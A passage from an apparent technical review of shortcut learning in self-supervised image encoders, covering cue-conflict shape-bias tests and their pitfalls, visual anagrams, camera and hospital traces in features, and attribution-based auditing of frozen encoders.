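The learned alterations often drew over the planted symbol and made it unreadable, but left it intact in other views. The encoder therefore could not rely on the symbol alone, but encountered it often enough to learn it. With digits, both the object and the symbol became easier to recognise, but with letters, object accuracy fell slightly. The learned alterations were also slightly worse on plain CIFAR-10 images, so their advantage with shapes and digits probably does not come from being better in general.

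Keshav and Delattre removed the cue gradually during training instead. They began with jigsaw tiles that had no random shift, then slowly increased the shift. The resulting features were better for classification than those from any fixed shift they tried, though they used a small network trained on small images.

### Searching for unknown cues

Several recent methods look for candidate shortcuts automatically, but many start from supervised models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where in an image a shortcut and the intended task contribute to a model's output, then groups images with similar patterns. On five labelled datasets, including chest X-rays and skin images, it could identify small groups of images that contained a large share of the errors. An auditor could use it on a self-supervised encoder with a classifier on top, but it would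 find shortcuts in the classifier's task, which may differ from those in the pretext task.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searches for frequency shortcuts, which are patterns of fine or coarse detail that a model can use to recognise a class. People inspecting photographs can easily overlook these patterns.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanation methods, which trace a model's output back to parts of its input, and reports that models trained without labels are often right for the wrong reasons. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores images by whether the patches most important to a model lie outside the object, and compares supervised, DINO and MAE models. The method flagged ImageNet photographs in which a watermark influenced the model more than the object did. In some examples, DINO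 and MAE used the object while the supervised model did not, but selected examples cannot show which kind of training leads to less reliance on shortcuts.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks DINOv2's features into many simpler ones, such as a feature that responds to cars, then suppresses one at a time to see how predictions change. Suppressing the car feature removed the cars from a predicted map of the scene, along with a van. An auditor who found a feature for watermarks could suppress it to test whether a prediction made from the encoder's features depends on it. This would not show whether watermarks had kept the encoder from learning something else.

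Some cues are hard to find in any of these ways. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that filtering training images cannot guarantee reliable features, because spurious correlations are partly unobservable. Maps of important image regions can highlight a logo, but they are less useful for a compression trace or a colour histogram, which covers the whole image. An auditor still has to guess what that cue is and edit it.

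## Cue-conflict tests and how far their scores can be trusted

Ablation usually requires retraining a network, which few auditors can afford for a large encoder. They can instead test a finished model with cue-conflict images. Each image combines two cues that point to different answers, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin, and the model's answer indicates which cue it followed.

The best-known cue-conflict test sets shape against texture. Texture is informative, but an encoder that recognises objects by texture alone has probably taken a shortcut.

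### Building an image with two answers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tried removing texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but in which shape and texture disagreed.

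They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks they planned to test classified correctly.

They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its features in a trained network match the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in all. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these, so the other 1,200 had a conflict.

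An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as "tabby cat". The researchers mapped these to the 16 categories with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When a network is unsure, the rule for combining class probabilities into a category score can matter. For example, adding them up may favour categories with many classes, such as dogs.

### What the score leaves out

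Shape bias is the share of answers that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 conflict images. Its answer matches the shape on 300, the texture on 200, and neither on 500. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 60%, which leaves out half its answers. A network with 600 shape and 400 texture answers would also score 60%, and so would one with 30 and 20, even though its other 950 answers match neither shape nor texture.

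Fewer usable answers also make the score less certain. The standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 usable answers and about 7 with 50. The true uncertainty is larger because all the images come from the same 160 objects and 48 textures, so they are not independent.

Geirhos and colleagues found that shape bias in the supervised networks they tested ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1% (people scored 95.9%). They note that many of the images seemed hard for both networks and people to recognise.

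Scores for nominally identical networks can also differ widely. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) points out that AlexNet's 42.9% came from a version written in one software library, while a version in another scored 25.3%. Different cropping during training may explain some of this gap.

### An encoder without classes

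A self-supervised encoder outputs features, not categories, so computing a shape-bias score requires adding a classifier. Hermann and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a classifier on its features using ordinary labeled ImageNet photographs, and then used it to classify the conflict images. The score therefore measures the encoder and the classifier together.

Changing the classifier moved the score by a few points. An AlexNet encoder trained to predict rotation had a shape bias of 51.1% with a linear probe on its last convolutional layer and 47.0% with a larger, three-layer classifier. With 50% as the dividing line, the encoder counts as shape-biased with the first classifier and texture-biased with the second. But its shape bias was well above the supervised encoder's in both cases, so the comparison between encoders was more stable than the score.

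The probe's training data can matter much more. If texture predicts the label in those data, a probe on a frozen encoder may learn to follow texture. Park, Lee and colleagues found this with several encoders, including DINOv2, in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). The choice of layer can also matter, especially for models trained to predict rotations or masked parts of images.

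These differences make it risky to compare scores from separate studies. Hermann and colleagues report a shape bias of 37.0% for SimCLR, while Minderer and colleagues measured 28.9% in their experiments with the lens. The two encoders had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 69.2% and 68.9%.

### Objectives and augmentations

Hermann and colleagues compared several training objectives on the same architecture, ResNet-50, to find out whether the pretext task affects shape bias. One objective, BigBiGAN, trains an image generator and an encoder together. The table gives shape and texture answers as shares of all the conflict images.

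| Training | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| Exemplar | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| Supervised with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

All six scores are below 50%. The rotation encoder's shape bias was 10.4 points higher than the supervised network's, but the encoder followed shape on only 0.7% more of the images. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from fewer texture answers, and most of the answers the encoder gave instead matched neither cue. The researchers suggest that textures that look the same in any orientation don't help predict rotation. This would explain why the encoder used texture less, but it is not evidence that the encoder learned more about shape.

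SimCLR shows a similar but weaker pattern. If it had given only as many shape answers as the supervised network, its shape bias would still have been about 31% because it gave few texture answers. Roughly two thirds of its advantage in shape bias therefore came from giving fewer texture answers.

The last row of the table suggests that SimCLR's augmentations matter more than its contrastive loss, because a supervised network with the same augmentations scored higher. But that network also used SimCLR's long training schedule, so the augmentations may not account for the whole increase.

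With AlexNet, the rotation encoder again scored highest, at 47.0%. The supervised and Exemplar encoders scored 29.8% and 29.9%. Their scores were close even though the supervised encoder followed shape on more of the images (17.5% versus 12.6%), because the Exemplar encoder also followed texture less often.

The researchers tested augmentations separately, on supervised networks. Training on the centre of each photograph instead of random crops raised shape bias in all four architectures they tried, by 4.6 to 9.3 points. A random crop may contain only a leg or a piece of fur, which makes the outline a less reliable cue than the texture.

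They then added augmentations to a ResNet-50 one after another. Colour distortion raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, blur raised it to 30.7%, and random noise to 36.1%. Requiring every crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph, instead of 8%, raised it to 48.7%. With stronger augmentation and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

In this case the network did use shape more. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

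Larger crops would be harder to use in view matching because they would make it easier to match views by their edges. The smaller crops that encourage texture bias therefore also block that shortcut.

The architecture does not seem to prevent a network from using shape. When the researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on large letters made of small copies of another letter, both learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

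### Shape that the classifier does not use

A model with a low shape bias can still encode shape in its features. Hermann and colleagues tested this with a supervised ResNet-50 whose predictions matched the shape on 15.7% of the conflict images. They froze the model and trained a linear probe to classify shape from the features just before the final pooling step. The probe reached 66.2% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A probe for texture reached 80.9%.

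Shape was easier to decode than texture in AlexNet's last convolutional layer (77.9% compared with 65.6%). It became harder to decode in the later layers, which seem to discard some of the information about shape.

Shape was decodable, but the classifier made little use of it. A new probe could use it more, which matters for a self-supervised encoder because it may be used for many tasks. But the decoding figures probably overstate how easy that would be, because the probes were trained on other conflict images and had to separate only 16 categories, while the original classifier was trained only on photographs and had 1,000 classes.

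### Comparing features directly

An auditor can avoid class labels altogether by asking which of two images lies nearer to a conflict image in feature space. Let $x$ be a cat with elephant skin, $s$ another image with a cat's shape, and $t$ another image with elephant skin. The encoder $f$ favours shape on this trial if

$$\text{sim}(f(x), f(s)) > \text{sim}(f(x), f(t)).$$

The share of trials where this holds is a label-free version of shape bias. An encoder insensitive to both cues would score about 50%.

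The two candidates have to be equally similar to $x$ in other respects. If $s$ is a cat on a white background and $t$ is a close-up of skin that fills the frame, $x$ may be closer to $t$ just because style transfer has also covered the background of $x$ with texture. One candidate is always closer, even if both are far from $x$, so it helps to include an unrelated image as a third candidate.

Hermann and colleagues ran a version of the test that avoids both problems. They classified each conflict image by its five nearest neighbours among the other conflict images, excluding any made from the same object photograph or texture picture. They then recorded whether the predicted class matched the image's shape, its texture, both or neither. The last column below gives the shape bias calculated from the neighbour results for ResNet-50.

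| Training | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | Shape bias, probe (%) | Shape bias, neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 4.3 | 60.5 | 21.9 | 6.6 |
| Rotation | 3.3 | 42.7 | 32.3 | 7.2 |
| Exemplar | 0.3 | 40.8 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| BigBiGAN | 15.9 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The rotation and BigBiGAN encoders had nearly the same shape bias when measured with a probe. When measured with nearest neighbours, BigBiGAN's hardly changed, but the rotation encoder's fell to about the level of the supervised network. A probe can probably ignore directions that still affect the distances between features, as with position in patch features. The neighbour result is therefore the better guide for using an encoder in image search, and the probe result is the better guide for training a classifier on it.

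### What style transfer does to an image

All these scores depend on a conflict image containing one object's shape and another's texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the images do not separate the two cleanly. The texture pictures also contribute colours and small shapes. If a network classifies an image as a clock because the texture contains clock faces, it is arguably responding to shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the object's shape does.

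Hermann and colleagues raise two further problems. People who tried to name the texture were right on only 14.2% of the images, so the texture may not be clear even to someone looking for it. Style transfer also relies on the features of a network trained on ImageNet, so the images depend partly on the kind of model they are used to test.

Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated some of this with a control experiment. They filled an object's silhouette with a texture on a white background instead of using style transfer. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers consider the results broadly consistent with the main experiment but much harder to interpret, because the images don't clearly separate shape from texture.

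A later test on many more networks supports the same conclusion. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it does when a network trains on stylised images. Part of the texture bias measured with the original images therefore comes from the background, although a blank background may also raise the score by making the outline easier to see.

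### Suppressing one cue at a time

Another objection is that a cue-conflict test forces a model to choose between two cues that it could use together. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

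The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in how they were trained, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
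| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. However, the edits were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between cues. In the researchers' own measurements, a filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about 52% of the texture in ImageNet photographs, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably perform worse on the shuffled images than on the filtered ones. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces and breaks up any texture with a pattern larger than one piece.

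Comparing networks under the same edit is safer. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 6-by-6 shuffle, with no change in architecture. This agrees with the finding that augmentation has a large effect on shape bias.

The comparison did not include DINO or MAE encoders. Of the models tested, CLIP, which learns from captions, is the closest to a self-supervised one. The method would work on any frozen encoder with a probe trained on unaltered photographs, but an encoder might do well after an edit because it was trained on similar images. Most view-matching methods train on greyscale and blurred views, and a jigsaw network is trained almost entirely on shuffled pieces.

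To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues also correct for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With this measure, networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape. Those trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture. A high shape bias is therefore not always desirable. For example, an encoder for satellite images may need texture to tell a field from a residential area.

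The same correction changes how a test on contrastive encoders should be interpreted. Zhuang tested the encoders on 261 silhouettes made from CIFAR-10 images. The silhouettes keep the outline but not the colour or texture. The supervised network classified 60.9% correctly, compared with 56.7% for SimSiam, 55.2% for MoCo and 46.7% for SimCLR. Zhuang concludes that contrastive features contain less information about shape than supervised features do.

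But the supervised network was also more accurate on ordinary images, at 95.2% compared with about 88%. After correction for this difference and for guessing, the supervised network and SimSiam both kept about 60% of their accuracy, MoCo 58% and SimCLR 47%, so only SimCLR is clearly behind. These figures are approximate because the ordinary accuracies are for the whole test set, not just the 261 images used to make the silhouettes.

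### One set of pieces, two animals

Neither style transfer nor suppression directly tests whether a model recognises how an object's parts are arranged. A network could choose the shape label for a cue-conflict image by detecting an ear, regardless of where the ear is. Doshi and colleagues developed a test for this using visual anagrams, in which the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

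The pairs come from a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once treating the picture as one animal and once treating the rearranged picture as the other. Combining the two estimates produced pieces that suit both animals. The two pictures have identical local texture, so a vision model that ignores how the pieces are arranged cannot get both right.

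The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which the model recognises both animals:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{both images of pair } i \text{ correct}\big]$$

With nine possible animals, random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score does not rise just because a model gets worse at recognizing texture.

The base-size DINOv2 scored 61.1%, compared with 23.6% for a supervised vision transformer and 16.7% for a supervised ResNet-50. SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, reached 77.8%. The test has only 72 pairs, so DINOv2's score has a margin of error of about 11 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish DINOv2 from the supervised transformer but too large to rank models with similar scores.

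It is less certain that self-supervision caused the difference. DINOv2 was also more accurate on ImageNet, at 84.1% compared with 76.4%, and had different training data. Accuracy does not explain SigLIP's result, since SigLIP reached only 75.0% on ImageNet. The masked models tested, including MAE and BEiT, had classifier heads fine-tuned on ImageNet. If the encoders were fine-tuned too, those scores would partly reflect training on labels.

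Anagram scores also differ from shape-bias scores. Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% by training it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks. Doshi and colleagues found that such training had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64. Training on repainted images seems to make the network rely less on texture without improving its ability to recognize how parts fit together.

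A model might still solve an anagram from the borders between pieces, as the early jigsaw networks used edges. To check this, the researchers tested BagNets, which cannot combine information from areas more than 33 pixels wide. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so fine detail at the borders is not enough. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a somewhat larger area around a border might still help.

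Evidence from inside DINOv2 also suggests that it uses the arrangement. The score fell sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer draw only on patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones.

They also compared features without a classifier, by measuring the cosine similarity between features of pictures that had the same pieces but different animals, the same animal but different pieces, or neither in common. In models with higher anagram scores, sharing an animal tended to affect last-layer similarity more, and sharing pieces affected it less. The same was true among DINOv2 models alone, so the result does not depend on a classifier trained with labels. In one high-scoring model, the early layers still grouped pictures by their pieces, and grouping by animal appeared only after the middle of the network,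 so an auditor who compared features from an early layer would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

The anagrams are limited to nine kinds of animal, painted in black on grey, and to arrangements the diffusion model can produce. The test also covers only the layout of whole objects, not the recognition of individual parts.

### Colour, background and position

The same approach works for other pairs of cues. To test colour against shape, one can swap the colours of two objects with typical colours, such as a lemon and a strawberry, while keeping their lightness and outlines. This does not work for cars, which come in many colours, but a label-free test can use them by measuring whether the features of a red car are closer to those of a blue car or a red cup.

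Whether an encoder favours shape or colour depends on how different the colours are. It might put the red car closer to an orange car than to the red cup, but closer to the cup than to a blue car. Testing a range of colour differences is therefore better than reporting one score. We expect an encoder trained with the usual colour distortion to favour shape across a wider range than one trained with Planckian jitter, which preserves more colour information.

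One can test whether a model relies on the object or the background by pasting the object onto a background from another category and counting the answers that match each. Accuracy alone does not provide both counts. BYOL, trained with replaced backgrounds, correctly classified 84.0% of objects on the wrong background, but the other 16% of its answers could have matched the background or neither category. If 12% of all answers matched the background, the object would account for 87.5% of the answers that matched either one. If only 2% did, that share would be 97.7%. The background also covers most of the picture in many photographs, so the objection about unequal area applies here too.

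A good score on one pair of cues may only weakly predict a good score on another. Among the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, a measure of reliance on the object rather than the background had a correlation of only 0.32 with shape bias, but 0.76 with the anagram score.

For masked models, a useful conflict is between a patch's content and its position. For example, a test can compare the features of a patch of sky from the top left of one photograph with those of a similar patch of sky from the top right of another, and with those of a patch of wall from the top left of a third. If the wall's features are often closer, the model's features probably encode position more strongly than content.

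## Auditing a pretrained encoder without retraining it

Most people who use a self-supervised encoder download it already trained, often without access to its training images. They can still test three things about a suspected cue: whether a probe can read it from the frozen features, whether it affects which images the encoder places close together, and whether a classifier built on the features depends on it. These tests can't show whether the cue kept the encoder from learning better features. Testing that requires retraining the encoder with the cue removed.

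### Reading the camera from the features

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of cameras and image processing in 47 frozen encoders. Eleven were supervised, 12 were self-supervised (versions of DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3) and 24 were language-supervised, like CLIP. Language-supervised encoders are trained on captions that people wrote, though researchers often count them as self-supervised, and they behaved differently from the self-supervised encoders in these tests.

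The researchers first reprocessed photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist, picking a setting at random for each training image, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting. Because the choice was random, a photograph's content could not help the probe. With six JPEG settings, guessing would be right 17% of the time, but probes on language-supervised encoders could exceed 80% on ImageNet. They could also exceed 80% for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy for every kind of processing. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest to identify for all three groups of encoders.

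Existing photographs were not assigned to cameras at random, so a photograph's content may predict its camera. For example, people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. For this test, the team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data, put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and masked the central 95% of every picture. The encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects with this much of the image masked.

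Probes could still identify the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every language-supervised encoder and 30% for some, but no self-supervised encoder reached 30%. The gap between the groups was narrower than for processing, and self-supervised encoders gave the best result for some camera settings. Accuracy was higher without the mask. Part of that difference probably came from content, but the mask also hides most of the pixels in which a camera could leave a trace, so the masked result is better read as a lower estimate and the unmasked result as an upper one.

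### Which images become neighbours

A trace can be readable but too weak to affect similarity. To test its effect, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of each Flickr photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or other). The share was 70.0% for a large CLIP model, 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. If the two kinds were equally common, an encoder that ignored the camera would score about 50%, or a little more if people photograph different things with their phones, so the DINOv2 figure is weak evidence of a camera effect.

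A second collection removed the difference in content. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used one photograph of each pair to search for the other among distractors. All 47 encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query. The drop was largest for language-supervised encoders, one of which fell from almost perfect with distractors from the other camera type to below 85%. The camera therefore also affects similarity in self-supervised encoders, but less than in language-supervised ones.

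Most robustness tests would miss this. In a further experiment, the researchers classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours and varied the processing. When every training image had one JPEG setting and the test image had another, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal, because the mismatch was the same for all the training images and gave none an advantage. Accuracy fell much more when only the images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting. Again, the language-supervised encoders were the most affected and the self-supervised ones the least. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference.

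An auditor should therefore vary how the cue correlates with the classes, not just add it to all the test images. The two extreme arrangements are artificial because they require a different training set for each test image, but a photo archive in which one class came mostly from one source could come close to them.

The researchers suspected that self-supervised encoders are less affected because view-matching methods heavily distort their training images. To test this, they trained a CLIP model on 15 million captioned photographs with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The distortions greatly reduced both the probe's accuracy on processing settings and the effect of processing on classification, but they reduced camera traces less consistently. The comparison is convincing because the data and the loss stayed the same. However, distortion cannot be the whole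 explanation, because SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than other language-supervised encoders do, even though it was also trained without heavy distortions.

The self-supervised group contained no encoder trained by masked prediction alone. MAE does not need colour distortion, so it may keep more of these traces than DINO does.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

In pathology, the hospital is the equivalent of the camera. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so slides from one hospital tend to look alike whatever disease they show. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten encoders for pathology slides in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Self-supervised training is standard in this field.

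They used 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer, and measured what each patch had in common with its 50 nearest neighbours. If $y_i$ is the cancer type of patch $i$, $c_i$ its medical centre, and $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ those of its $j$-th neighbour, the *robustness index* is

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(y_{ij} = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(c_{ij} = c_i)}, \qquad k = 50.$$

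If on average 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

An index of 1 is a low standard, because features with no information about cancer type or centre would score about 1. The dataset contains 20 combinations of cancer type and centre with 100 patches each, and two patches picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. Most of these encoders scored lower than that baseline, although their features contain a great deal of information about cancer. Reporting the two counts separately helps, because the ratio alone cannot distinguish an encoder whose features contain no information about the centre from one whose features contain no information at all.

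The hospital was also easy to decode. A linear classifier identified it with 99.3% accuracy from Phikon-v2's features and 95.6% from UNI's, compared with 83.0% and 71.3% for cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer encoders, summarises these results and puts accuracy on the hospital between 93% and 99% for nine of the ten encoders. The exception was an older encoder trained with MoCo v3, at 69.2%, which was also poor at recognising cancer (48.6%). Virchow2 was among the nine, so the hospital can be decoded almost perfectly from its features even though cancer type has slightly more influence on its neighbours. An auditor who only trained a probe would have seen little difference between Virchow2 and the rest.

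De Jong and colleagues then tested whether the medical centre caused mistakes. They classified patches by their nearest neighbours and, for each misclassified patch, examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so if the centre did not matter, a fifth of those neighbours should come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than the index because it links the nuisance cue to particular errors.

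Larger training sets may help. A later comparison of 20 encoders by Kömen and colleagues, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no encoder was fully robust. These scores can't be compared with de Jong's because de Jong's index has no maximum. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from one hospital to another. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* still treated the problem as unsolved. It fine-tunes ten encoders for robustness and tests them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

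### Tracing a similarity score to pixels

All these tests need a label for the cue, such as the name of the hospital. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, by Kauffmann and colleagues, takes two images that an encoder represents as similar and calculates which parts of them produce the similarity. An auditor can then look for cues that nobody has labelled.

The method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with one output of a network and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this down to the pixels. The similarity between images $x$ and $x'$ is a sum over features, $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, so BiLRP traces each feature back in both images and multiplies the results:

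$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every pixel of the first image is paired with every pixel of the second, and each pair gets a share of the similarity. Suppose two photographs of trucks have just two features. The first equals 3 in both photographs and comes entirely from a logo, and the second equals 1 and comes entirely from the truck. The similarity is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$, of which BiLRP assigns 9 to the pair of logos. Real images have too many pairs to show, so the researchers add up the shares over patches and draw lines between the patches that matter most.

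They first applied it to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, which supplied all the positive cases. A classifier on the encoder's features was 88.6% accurate, averaged over the two classes. BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 X-rays were similar largely because both had writing on them.

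The classifier had the weakness this would predict. It got all 45 NIH images in the test set right but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub X-rays (40%). With so few X-rays, that rate could easily be 10 points too high or too low, but the contrast with the NIH images is still clear.

The researchers then compared CLIP with two view-matching encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on ImageNet. CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the corner, while the other two encoders' scores came from the trucks. In photographs of people with fish, all three encoders responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. To see whether this affected classification, the researchers trained linear classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers on photographs with a logo added to every image, and the fish classifiers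 on only those photographs that contained people.

| Encoder | Trucks: original / logo added (%) | Fish: original / with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 / 80.5 | 86.5 / 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 / 74.5 | 82.2 / 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 / 80.2 | 83.1 / 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 / 83.2 | 86.2 / 84.2 |

The truck result is easier to interpret than the fish result because each photograph serves as its own control. Logos affected CLIP but had almost no effect on the view-matching encoders. The fish test compared different photographs, and those with people in them may be harder, as the supervised network's loss of 2.0 points suggests. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than the supervised network, and Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more.

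Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come more from the training method than from the data. They argue that a person in the middle of a photograph remains visible after random cropping and is enough to match two views, so training an encoder to match views does little to make it represent the fish. This resembles feature suppression, but the fish classifiers still reached over 80%, so the encoders had kept some information about the fish. CLIP's sensitivity to writing is harder to attribute to its training method, because it was also trained on different images from the other two.

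BiLRP can also guide a repair. In an early layer of CLIP, removing the feature maps that responded most to text raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, without reducing accuracy on the original photographs. This repair requires no retraining, but it would be a poor choice for an encoder that also has to read signs.

The same paper reports that resizing affected PatchCore, a method that finds manufacturing defects by comparing the features of image patches from a frozen network with those of flawless products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the researchers switched to resizing software that smooths fine detail better. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, interpolation hardly affected object recognition, so how much a trace matters depends on the later task. Defects are often small, so a method that looks for them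 has to respond to fine detail.

### Separating the probe from the encoder

A classifier trained on frozen features can pick up a nuisance cue from its own training data. In their experiments on early cue precision, Park and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be.

They gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own texture and overlaid a texture on every photograph. In the probe's training data, the texture matched the object's class with probability $p$ and otherwise came from one of the other classes. With $K$ classes, the texture $T$ then carries

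$$I(Y;T) = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

bits of information about the label $Y$. Here $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the texture matches, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other class it comes from if it does not. For $K = 10$ and $p = 0.75$, this is 3.32 − 0.81 − 0.79, or about 1.72 bits. The amount is zero when $p = 0.10$, because the texture then matches only as often as it would by chance, and 3.32 bits when $p = 1$, enough to identify the class without looking at the object.

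Each probe was tested in four ways. In the matched test, texture and object agreed as often as in training. In the conflict test they always disagreed. Conflict accuracy is how often the answer followed the object, and texture choice is how often it followed the texture. The texture-suppressed test removed the texture overlay. The object-suppressed test blurred the object heavily and mixed it at 10% with 90% texture, to see whether texture alone could produce an answer. The table gives averages over seven sets of features.

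| $p$ | Matched accuracy (%) | Conflict accuracy (%) | Texture choice in conflict (%) | Accuracy, texture suppressed (%) | Texture choice, object suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.25 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 66.1 | 23.9 |
| 0.50 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 | 48.0 |
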